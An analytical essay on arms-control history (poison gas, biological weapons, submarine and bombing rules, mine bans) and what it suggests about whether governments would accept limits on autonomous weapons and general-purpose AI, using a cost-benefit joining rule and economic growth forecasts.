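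The leaders of the United States, China and Russia discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised further dialogue but announced no limits, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them," Trump said. China has more than 600 warheads and says the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 each, should make large cuts first. Russia wants any future talks with Washington to take account of the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. A new agreement may therefore need the consent of five governments rather than two.

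Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that inspections are also an obstacle because they endanger small forces more than large ones. Knowing where some of Russia's weapons are would do little to help an enemy destroy all of them, but the same knowledge about a smaller force could let the enemy destroy it. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes this point about possible talks in South Asia and the Middle East. It probably applies to China as well, although China's stated objection is the difference in arsenal size.

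### Poison gas

Limits on warships and missiles let states keep much of what they had, but the ban on chemical weapons requires them to give up all of them. If chemical weapons were militarily valuable, the ban would be strong evidence against the claim that bans succeed only on weapons of low military utility.

The first attempt to keep gas out of war failed. In 1899 European governments banned shells that spread poison gas. In April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine. Germany argued that canisters were not shells. The gas killed or injured six thousand French soldiers and others fled, but the Germans were reluctant to advance into their own gas and failed to exploit the opening. Within months both sides were using gas. By 1918 armies had fired some 66 million gas shells, yet gas caused about 90,000 of the war's 17 million deaths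 and had little effect on the outcome.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol again banned the use of gas, though many governments reserved the right to use it if an enemy did so first. This time the rule largely held, even though all the main powers had gas when the Second World War began. Scharre and Lamberth think the main difference was experience. In 1915 generals hoped gas might break the deadlock in the trenches, but by 1939 they knew it would change little and bring retaliation.

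That explanation is hard to reconcile with their use of gas elsewhere as an example of an effective weapon that states gave up. The two views are compatible only if gas is useful enough to be worth having but not useful enough to justify a gas war, which seems roughly true when both armies have masks.

The military historian Bret Devereaux rates gas lower. In *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), he argues that it works poorly against modern armies, which move quickly, spread out and carry protective equipment, and that high explosives do more damage to them for the same effort. On his view, the great powers banned a weapon they did not need, while weaker armies that fight from fixed positions still find it useful. The use of gas since 1925 mostly fits this view. Italy used it in Ethiopia, Japan in China, Egypt in Yemen, Iraq against Iran and the Syrian government against its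 own people. In nearly all these cases, the victims had little protection and could not reply in kind.

Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald reject both explanations in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996). They argue that armies often use weapons that do not decide wars, so modest utility cannot explain why they hardly used gas. They also think the stigma helped make gas less useful, because officers who disliked it did not train for it or plan for its use, and so were not ready to use it when war came. Their best example is the Pacific war. By 1944 Japan had little ability to retaliate against American forces, and its soldiers were fighting from caves and tunnels where gas would have been very effective. American planners proposed using it on Iwo Jima, but President Roosevelt refused, and nearly 7,000 Americans died taking the island.

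This is strong evidence that something besides low utility restrained the United States, which had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, but weaker evidence that a taboo would have held under any pressure. Germany could still have retaliated against British cities in early 1945, and Japan against Chinese civilians. American officers also considered gas for the planned invasion of Japan, and Britain was ready to use it on its own soil. Scharre and Lamberth write that the British planned to gas ports under German occupation and preferred explosives for the beaches. But in June 1940 the head of the British army, John Dill, proposed gassing German troops as they landed. He evidently thought it would work and was prepared to break the rule if the country's survival was at stake.

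The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further and required members to destroy their stocks. After years of argument in Congress, the United States had begun making new nerve gas shells in December 1987, which suggests that the army wanted chemical weapons. But the government justified the shells mainly as a deterrent to Soviet gas, so they would lose most of their purpose if the Soviet Union disarmed. In 1990 the two countries agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks.

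The convention also addresses the problem of inspections by giving the job to a third party, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. A member may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but the host can shield equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons. No government demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The system has not caught every violation. Syria continued to use gas after joining in 2013, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018.

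### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without asking other states to do the same. The weapons had some military value. A year earlier, American trials near a Pacific atoll had suggested that one of them could make people ill across more than 2,000 square kilometres. But biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may spread to the attacker's own side, and Nixon spoke of their "potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States also had nuclear weapons, which could do anything to an enemy that biological weapons could, and faster. It worried most that poorer states might acquire biological weapons as a cheap alternative to the bomb. It therefore gave up little by accepting a ban, which would protect its existing advantage if others joined.

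The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing, making and storing these weapons but had no inspections, so a member that suspected another of cheating could only complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

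Supporters of the low-utility claim can cite both superpowers. The United States saw little use for biological weapons and gave them up without a treaty. The Soviet Union wanted them and ignored the treaty it had signed. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme, but they are unusually hard to design for biological weapons because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put American security and commercial secrets at risk. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts this kind of deadlock.

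### Rules that collapsed in wartime

Before each world war, governments tried to restrict how submarines were used without giving them up. The rules required a captain to warn a merchant ship and see to the safety of its crew before sinking it. Scharre and Lamberth emphasize how impractical this was, since a submarine had no room for prisoners and was easy to ram or shoot once it surfaced. Britain made compliance harder by arming its merchant ships and telling them to fire on submarines that pursued them. Proposals to ban submarines failed in 1899 and in 1922, when France and others argued that the problem was how Germany had used them.

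The submarine was Germany's only effective way to cut off British supplies. German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping in April 1917 alone, and for a few months Germany seemed to have a real chance of winning the war this way. A simpler rule might have lasted longer, but it is hard to believe that any rule would have survived the chance to win the war. The United States had protested against German submarine attacks in 1915, but in December 1941 it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

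In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany accepted Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, but for almost a year Germany and Britain tried to avoid deliberately attacking each other's civilians. On 24 August 1940 German aircraft that had lost their way hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint ended. Scharre and Lamberth contrast this with the limit on gas. Both sides could recognize the line "no gas", but keeping to "only military targets" depended on how accurately a crew could bomb at night.

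They also regard city bombing as largely ineffective, which would make the rules on it a case where low utility was not enough for a ban to succeed. Leaders at the time expected more from it. The head of the Royal Air Force had claimed that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its physical effect. After the German army drove the British out of France in June 1940, Britain had almost no other way to attack Germany itself, so the bomber looked very useful compared with the alternatives.

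### The seabed, the moon and Antarctica

Some bans were easy because nobody had much use for what they prohibited. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases in Antarctica, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned them on the moon. Both allow members to visit each other's installations. The superpowers accepted more openness in these treaties than they did for missiles at the time, probably because a visitor to Antarctica or the moon would find nothing to exploit.

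In the talks that led to the 1971 Seabed Treaty, the Soviet Union proposed removing all military equipment from the seabed and opening every installation there to inspection. The United States refused because it had sensors on the ocean floor to listen for Soviet submarines. The treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, which neither side was planning to install there, and allows the sensors.

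Even a powerful weapon can be easy to give up if a country has no enemies. Japan's rulers largely did without firearms for about 250 years while no foreign power threatened them. Henry VIII of England restricted guns to the rich in 1523 and reversed the policy twenty years later, when he went to war with France.

### Sorting the cases

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 historical limits in a table that records the outcome and motive of each, but not the weapon's utility. The table below adds utility. It leaves out cases with unknown or mixed outcomes, orders by a single ruler or the medieval church, restraint without an agreement, export controls and the NPT, nuclear-free zones and test bans, and general rules against poison and needless injury. Merging the entries on submarines, and separately those on chemical weapons, leaves 24 cases.

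A weapon counts here as having high utility if the relevant governments believed that nothing else could do its job nearly as well, either when they accepted the limit or when they first had reason to break it. Outcomes are classified as in Scharre and Lamberth, except that a limit that later collapsed counts as having held if it lasted at least ten years.

| | Held | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| **High utility** | Capital ships (1922); missile defences (1972); long-range nuclear forces (1972–2026); intermediate-range missiles (1987); conventional forces in Europe (1990) | Gas shells (1899); bombing of undefended cities (1907); submarine attacks on merchant ships (1907–36); rules on using landmines (1980) |
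| **Low utility** | Poisoned bullets (1675); exploding bullets (1868); expanding bullets (1899); chemical weapons (1925, 1993); Antarctica (1959); the moon (1967); weapons of mass destruction in orbit (1967); the seabed (1971); biological weapons (1972); changing the environment as a weapon (1976); fragments that X-rays cannot detect (1980); blinding lasers (1995); landmines (1997); cluster munitions (2008) | Explosives dropped from balloons (1899) |

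On this coding, limits held for 14 of the 15 low-utility weapons and 5 of the 9 high-utility ones. This supports the claim that low utility makes limits more likely to succeed, but counts against the claim that low utility is necessary.

The result depends heavily on how we judge utility. If we go by how well weapons turned out to work, missile defences, gas in 1915 and city bombing count as low-utility. Limits then held for 15 of 18 low-utility weapons and 4 of 6 high-utility ones, a much smaller gap. If we ignore substitutes and ask only whether a weapon is effective in battle, chemical weapons, cluster munitions and expanding bullets count as high-utility, and the figures become 11 of 12 and 8 of 12. Police forces prefer expanding bullets because they stop people more reliably, yet armies have mostly gone without them for over a century.

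The table also makes arms control look more successful than it was, because it mainly lists agreements that governments reached. It omits the missile freeze proposed in 1964 and the limits on air and land forces that governments failed to negotiate between the world wars. Most failures of this kind probably concerned weapons that states valued.

None of the five limits in the top left is still working. The limits on tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe stopped working when Russia suspended its participation in 2007. All five also left their members with some of the weapons or a fairly close substitute, so none is a full counterexample.

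The successes and failures in the top row also differ in the type of rule. All five successes limited what states could own or deploy in peacetime, when each could watch the others and respond, while all four failures were rules about how to use a weapon in war. If chemical weapons belong in the top row, they are the only valued weapon in the table that the great powers largely refrained from using while fighting a major war against each other. Much of the case against the strict claim therefore depends on how useful gas was to the armies of 1939 to 1945.

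## What limits on AI would cost governments

The limits in the previous section each covered one weapon or one class of forces. A "limit on AI" can mean several things, and governments would give up more under some than under others. States could restrict autonomous weapons, which would take some military utility away from their armies. They could restrict particular uses of AI, such as launching nuclear weapons, which would often mean giving up less. Or they could stop companies and laboratories from building more capable general-purpose systems. Armies would lose something from that too, and ordinary people would lose some of the income they might have earned.

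Governments have spent years negotiating over autonomous weapons, so we can see how they respond to proposed limits. For general-purpose AI systems, we mostly have to rely on what governments say they expect to gain from them.

### The talks in Geneva

The CCW's members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. At their 2021 Review Conference, a majority wanted curbs, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*. In 2023 the members gave a group of government experts until 2026 to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without saying whether the instrument would be binding.

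*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support for a two-level treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and put conditions on all others. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. The number passed 70 within one week in March 2026, when a group of African states joined the call, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF. By September, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states, including 70 of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a majority.

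According to the same account, Russia and the United States weakened the draft by insisting on the removal of references to the design and development of the weapons, to ethical considerations, and to whether a weapon is predictable and reliable. The deletion of "design and development" matters most for the low-utility claim, because a rule that covers only use lets an army keep building the weapon and decide later whether to use it.

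The Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand, IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports. Delegates avoided the block by talking informally. Nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules, while the United States, Israel and Russia spoke against them, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations.

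Neither side got what it wanted. Early on Saturday 21 November, the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The conference's president told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

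The split roughly fits the low-utility claim, since the states that objected most are developing the weapons. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules. Reports differ on France and Germany. As the conference opened, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) listed both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. By the end, France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

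Some governments' positions fit the claim less well. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying The Guardian, reported in *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* that Ukraine, China and Iran all supported a new protocol or said they were open to one. Ukraine is fighting for its survival with drones and has as much use for autonomy as any country. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots points out that some of the states calling for negotiations have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons.

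A government gives up very little by supporting an unwritten treaty, though. Finland voted for the yearly resolution on the mine ban until shortly before it left the treaty. A government can also back a protocol more easily if it expects Russia to block it. It may also hope that the treaty will define the banned weapons narrowly. In 2022 China proposed defining "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as those that, among other things, nobody can switch off after launch and that learn to exceed human expectations. Armed forces don't want a weapon like that, so China would give up nothing by agreeing to ban it.

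### What autonomy adds on the battlefield

The best evidence that autonomy is useful comes from Ukraine, where both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Mother Jones reports that many drones there carry software that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack. If jamming cuts the link, the drone can still hit its target.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the middle of each range, an army would need between one and two drones per hit instead of about seven. Her figures do not come from a controlled trial, but even half that improvement would matter a great deal to an army short of drones and pilots.

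Bondar's figures compare autonomous guidance with a radio link that the enemy may be jamming, but a treaty would leave a better substitute legal. Both armies also control drones through a thin fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam. The cable is heavy, can snag, and limits the drone's range, but because it is available, Ukraine would lose less by giving up autonomous guidance than her figures suggest.

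A treaty might not ban this kind of guidance anyway. In most of these drones, a person picks the target and the software keeps the drone pointed at it, whereas the proposed rules mainly concern weapons that select targets themselves. Bruun and colleagues describe a long argument about this boundary. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, and warned that looser wording might include ordinary guided missiles. Most other states thought this definition was too narrow. Bruun and colleagues attribute these technical-sounding disputes to states' vested interests in what a future instrument would leave out. The CCW's members had a similar experience with the laser protocol, and an exemption for guidance over the last 500 metres would likewise spare the version that armies have found most useful.

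The military benefit of a weapon that chooses its own targets is much less clear. Activists cited by ABC News say that armed drones have struck independently in a few cases, but that no army has deployed them widely. Experts cited by IBTimes UK see no evidence that anyone has yet used fully autonomous lethal weapons. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) already counted the Harpy as fully autonomous. This Israeli drone circles over an area and attacks targets without human intervention.

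Reports from other wars are less informative. In the first half of 2026, drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties that the UN recorded in Sudan. Some of the drones were semi-autonomous, but the figure covers all drones and measures harm more than military value. Israel has used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets since October 2023, and the Pentagon hit over 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, Antena 3 reports. These systems suggest targets to people. Their use shows that both militaries want to choose targets faster, but nobody has published a comparison showing that the faster strikes achieved more.

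What armies do before a treaty is better evidence of how much they value a weapon than what their diplomats say during the negotiations. According to Stanciuc, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference. A government does not create a command for a weapon it thinks is useless. But few of these weapons are in service, so most of the value it sees must lie in the future, and U in the joining rule is then a guess about later wars. Estonia's government seems to have made the same sort of guess when it left the mine ban without planning to buy any mines.

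### Whether the campaign chose the wrong strategy

Rosert and Sauer explain the slow progress differently. They compared the campaign against "killer robots" with the earlier campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, and concluded that campaigners had copied methods that did not suit the new problem.

The campaign against autonomous weapons copies earlier campaigns by treating its target as a kind of weapon to ban. Soldiers can recognize a landmine, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and operators can switch on or off. An autonomous drone may look just like one that a person is flying. This makes it hard to stigmatize autonomous weapons, because stigma depends on a clear line between good and bad weapons. Autonomous weapons also cause no distinctive injury. Earlier campaigners could show people who had lost a leg to a mine, or ask audiences to imagine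 being blinded by a laser, but an autonomous drone wounds people in the same way as any other drone. The name "killer robots" gets attention, but it also makes the weapons sound like science fiction and gives opponents an excuse to call the talks premature.

Rosert and Sauer also thought the campaign's main legal argument, that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, might not last. The claim may be true today, but better software could weaken the argument or even reverse it. They recommended arguing instead that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They wanted a treaty to require human control over weapons rather than ban a category of weapon. They also suggested that the CCW's members vote by majority, since consensus is the CCW's custom and its text does not necessarily require it.

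In 2020, 30 CCW members supported the campaign's call for a ban, no influential state was leading the effort, and Norway and Canada had stayed fairly quiet. Scholars of international norms think a new rule begins to spread by itself once about a third of all states, or roughly 65, support it. So a failure in Geneva at that time could easily have resulted from too few supporters.

The explanation that the old framing was the main obstacle is weaker now. More than a third of states are ready to negotiate, although that is a smaller commitment than supporting a ban. The drafters have also moved towards what Rosert and Sauer recommended. Most states accept the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which puts the human's role at the centre of the text. The ICRC (2026) asks states to prohibit systems that target people directly and to restrict the others, which fits the argument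 from dignity quite well. If the old framing had been the main obstacle, the states that make these weapons should have become more willing to accept binding rules. But the United States and Russia insisted in September on changes that removed the reference to ethics, and they still opposed binding rules in November.

This favours the explanation from military utility but does not settle the question. Nobody tried majority voting, and under consensus Russia could have blocked a treaty even if the campaign for it had been perfectly designed. Rosert and Sauer say their method cannot rank the parts of a campaign by importance. A treaty written by willing states outside the CCW, like those on mines and cluster munitions, would be a better test because each government would have to decide whether to join.

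The two explanations also overlap, because what campaigners would call a framing problem also makes a ban less attractive to defence ministries. If autonomy is a function that almost any weapon might have, a broad ban threatens far more of an army's equipment than a ban on mines did, so U is larger. Inspectors also cannot see the function from outside, so each government has less reason to believe that its rivals have given it up, which makes p smaller.

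### Limits on particular uses

Some uses of AI should be much easier to give up. Few people want a computer to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. A person can make that decision in minutes, so a government loses little military utility by keeping a person in charge, unless it fears an attack that would arrive sooner.

In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that states keep human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the nine included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The American, British and French governments voted against the resolution even though they had said in 2022 that humans would stay in control of any decision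 to use their nuclear weapons.

Nuclear-armed states may have objected because the resolution treats human control as a stopgap until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The resolution also covers communications and other systems besides the launch decision, and governments may want more automation in those systems. Or they may not want states without nuclear weapons to tell them how to run their own. Whatever the reason, the vote is another sign that low military utility is not enough to make a government accept a rule.

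Broader rules on military AI have done no better with the leading powers. On the same day, the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 for informal talks on military AI, with the United States and Russia among the five opposed. An international conference on responsible military AI later produced a nonbinding declaration. According to Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*, fewer than half of the countries signed even that, neither the United States nor China did, and the resistance came from worries about losing a military advantage.

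A government gives up more by limiting its uses of AI when one general-purpose system does many jobs. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites press reports that the American military has used Anthropic's model Claude to assess intelligence, plan strikes and simulate battlefield situations. Anthropic refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance, or for fully autonomous lethal weapons until the models were reliable enough, and its relationship with the Pentagon broke down. The Pentagon may have objected only to a supplier setting the terms, without planning either use. Even so, a government is unlikely to accept many restrictions in a treaty if it won't accept two from a domestic contractor.

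### What governments expect from general-purpose systems

Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all AI, which hardly anyone proposes, to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". A limit on more capable systems would leave existing ones legal, much as a treaty could have let countries keep the steam engine while forbidding a better one. Such a limit would still affect nearly every part of the economy, because the same model can write software, help design a drug and plan an air strike.

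American leaders expect a great deal from AI. In January 2025 President Trump ordered his government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The next month, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not quite do what people intend. The same month, the White House Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, whose title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when the first countries to industrialize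 pulled far ahead of the others.

The Chinese government puts more emphasis on spreading AI through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan called "AI Plus". The plan's targets are for new AI devices and software agents to be in more than 70 per cent use by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. That October the Communist Party adopted proposals for the 2026–30 five-year plan, which include carrying out AI Plus in all areas. In April 2025 Xi Jinping had told the party's leaders that China must become self-reliant in AI.

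Both governments also acknowledge dangers. Xi said in the same speech that AI brings unprecedented risks, and under the American plan, officials are to test the most powerful models for threats to national security. But neither government concludes that it should slow down. Both have reasons to exaggerate their plans, since ambitious ones attract investors and may discourage rivals, so spending by the governments and their companies is a useful check on their statements.

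According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and $9 billion in China. The comparison overstates the American lead because it leaves out most Chinese state spending. In March 2025 China announced a state-backed fund meant to attract 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies. In January 2025 the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined Trump at the White House to announce plans to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The European Commission announced a plan in February to mobilize €200 billion for AI. In January 2026 the research firm Gartner forecast that the world would spend $2.5 trillion on AI that year, more than half of it on infrastructure.

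These are announcements and forecasts, and some of the money may never appear, but the sums are large enough to show that investors and officials mean much of what they say. Unlike AI, landmines were never expected to earn money for the armies that held them.

### How much growth to expect

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to national income. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, gives one of the lowest estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He starts from the roughly 20 per cent of work that AI could affect and assumes that companies will find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of that within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. He expects average savings of 14.4 per cent of total costs on those tasks. Multiplying the two gives a rise in productivity of 0.66 per cent over the decade, which he thinks is probably too high because the remaining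 tasks will be harder. Extra investment brings the effect on national income to about 1 per cent.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, published a slightly higher estimate in September 2025. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expect more. The highest estimate comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year may be possible. The last column below shows each estimate's effect over ten years.

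| Who made the estimate | What it says | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2025) | US income about 1 per cent higher over a decade | About 1 per cent richer |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | US income 1.5 per cent higher by 2035 | 1.5 per cent richer |
| IMF (January 2026) | World growth faster by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year | 1 to 8 per cent richer |
| OECD (2025) | Productivity growth faster by 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the countries best placed to use AI | 4 to 14 per cent richer |
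| Amodei (2026) | Total growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year | An economy 2.6 to 6.2 times as large |

Amodei's company would earn a good part of that growth, so he is not a neutral forecaster. But he also has in mind future systems that can do most of what skilled people do, while Acemoglu asks what happens as companies adopt AI much like today's. In June 2025, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas described one scenario in which AI makes incomes soar and another in which it drives humanity extinct. They saw little evidence for giving either much weight, and expected AI to add about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth.

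Governments tend to quote the higher estimates of AI's economic benefits. When Britain published its AI action plan in January 2025, it cited an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. As with landmines, the decision depends on what officials believe they would lose, and they have more reason to listen to optimists.

### The comparison with a mine ban

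A government that joined the Mine Ban Treaty gave up anti-personnel mines, one tool for slowing attackers, but kept its artillery, anti-vehicle mines and barbed wire. Outside the army, only a few manufacturers were worse off. A limit on general-purpose AI would affect the economy as well as defence, and most of the people who bore the cost would have nothing to do with war.

The joining rule needs another term to show this. Call it E, the civilian income that a country forgoes:

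B + pA > U + E + C

In the earlier example, B was 5, A was 10, U was 8 and C was 1, so a government would give up its weapon if it thought the chance that its rivals would follow was above 0.4. If it would also lose 4 in civilian income (E), that chance would have to be above 0.8. If E were 7, the government would refuse even if it were certain that its rivals would comply, because it would lose 16 and gain at most 15.

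Part of U disappears when the enemy disarms too, but E stays about the same, because a cure for a disease or a cheaper way to write software is worth about as much to a country whether or not its rivals have it. Getting rivals to accept the same limits therefore makes up for less of the loss with AI than it did with missiles or battleships. The exception is a government that mainly wants to stay richer than its rivals, as talk of dominance and divergence in Washington suggests the United States does. Such a government would mind slower growth less if everyone else slowed down too.

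B may also be larger. The mine ban mostly protected civilians in other countries or people living near old battlefields. A government that believed its own AI systems might cause a disaster at home would have a reason to limit them whatever its rivals did. When E is 4, raising B from 5 to 9 brings the threshold back down to 0.4. The decision therefore depends on how officials judge the lost growth and the avoided danger, neither of which has been measured.

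### Why the loss may be smaller than it looks

A limit on more capable AI systems would cost a country whatever growth those systems would have added, which the growth estimates mostly do not measure. Acemoglu's 1 per cent comes from spreading roughly the AI we already have, so a country could accept the limit and still get most of that gain. Companies could keep using existing systems in place of the prohibited ones, and they are still learning how to use them well. If Amodei is right about what better systems would add, the cost of the limit would be enormous.

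Governments also wouldn't have to destroy anything to limit AI systems that don't exist yet, whereas South Africa dismantled finished nuclear bombs and the mine treaty's members destroyed their stocks. No government can depend on an unbuilt system for its defence, which should make a limit easier to accept. But Lamberth and Scharre note that newness can also make a limit harder to accept, and in Geneva the United States seemed to be keeping its options open. Many of the data centres for training these systems already exist. Their owners would lose money under a limit and would lobby against it, much as an army resists giving up a weapon it has already bought.

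Finally, most governments have no frontier AI company to restrain. Stanford's report counts 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from all of Europe. For Austria or Ghana, U would be close to zero and E would be whatever their people might have gained as customers. A country that expects to pay foreign companies for AI, and to lose jobs to it, might think it would be better off with a limit. If the low-utility claim is right, such countries would probably join first, as states without nuclear weapons joined the TPNW. But their joining would do little to slow the laboratories in California and Hangzhou, just as the TPNW has done little to reduce the number of warheads.

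## Conditions under which governments might still accept limits on AI

Under the joining rule, a government accepts a limit when B + pA exceeds U + E + C, so large expected gains from AI do not rule out an agreement. Diplomats could choose limits that require giving up little, which keeps U and E small. They could make compliance easier to check, which raises p. They could persuade governments that AI endangers the country that builds it as well as its rivals, which raises B and A. Alternatively, countries without frontier AI companies could ban the most capable systems among themselves and hope that the stigma spreads to the countries that build them.

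### Limits that cost little

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had shown any wish to hand that decision to a computer, so neither gave up much or had much reason to cheat, which made verification less important. They set up no inspections, which would not have worked well anyway because an outsider can't easily see what part software plays in another country's launch procedures.

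On one account, Presidents Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives a fuller version, in which AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Taken literally, this would restrict weapons that both countries are developing. But "major" could mean almost anything, and an officer who approves a long list of targets in a few minutes would still count as involved. China's official news agency, which Rediff also quotes, gave a vaguer account in which Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. That same week, American diplomats in Geneva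 were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons.

Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status makes little difference to its success, and they cite the tacit restraint that the United States and the Soviet Union showed over anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. They think states comply mainly because they expect rivals to answer a violation in kind. This works only if rivals notice the violation. They can see an anti-satellite test, but they may never learn that an army has stopped requiring a person to approve its targets.

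Campaigners have proposed other limits of this sort. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent scientists and public figures launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on a set of prohibitions by the end of 2026. It suggested banning AI from launching nuclear weapons, which nearly repeats the Lima statement. Governments would also lose little by banning AI systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction, since most have renounced those weapons and the nuclear powers do not want other countries to get nuclear weapons. They would lose little by banning the release of hacking software that nobody controls, because it might damage the country that released it.

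Other suggestions on the list would require governments and companies to give up much more. Armies want autonomous weapons, some governments rely on mass surveillance, and AI companies are trying to automate their own research. The proposed red line on self-improving AI covers only systems that improve themselves without explicit human authorization, so a company could comply by authorizing the work. As with the laser protocol, the wording would make the ban easier to accept by still allowing what developers most want to do.

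Limits that require governments to give up little military advantage leave most of the danger in place, much as the Seabed Treaty banned seabed weapons that neither superpower was planning to deploy. Defenders of such limits can answer that small agreements lead to larger ones. Lamberth and Scharre observe that American and Soviet agreements on strategic weapons made further agreements easier. That may be true, but better relations could also have produced both the early and later agreements.

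Governments may refuse even a cheap limit, as the American, British and French votes against the UN resolution on nuclear command systems showed.

### Limits that rivals can check

Limits on more militarily useful technologies need better verification, because each side has more to gain by cheating. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that the difficulty of verification depends on how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how widely armies and businesses use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating. If the technology is widely used, that access will also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

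| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Long-range missiles since about 1970: rivals agreed on limits and could check them by satellite | Warships, tanks and artillery: some agreements, with no inspections or restricted ones |
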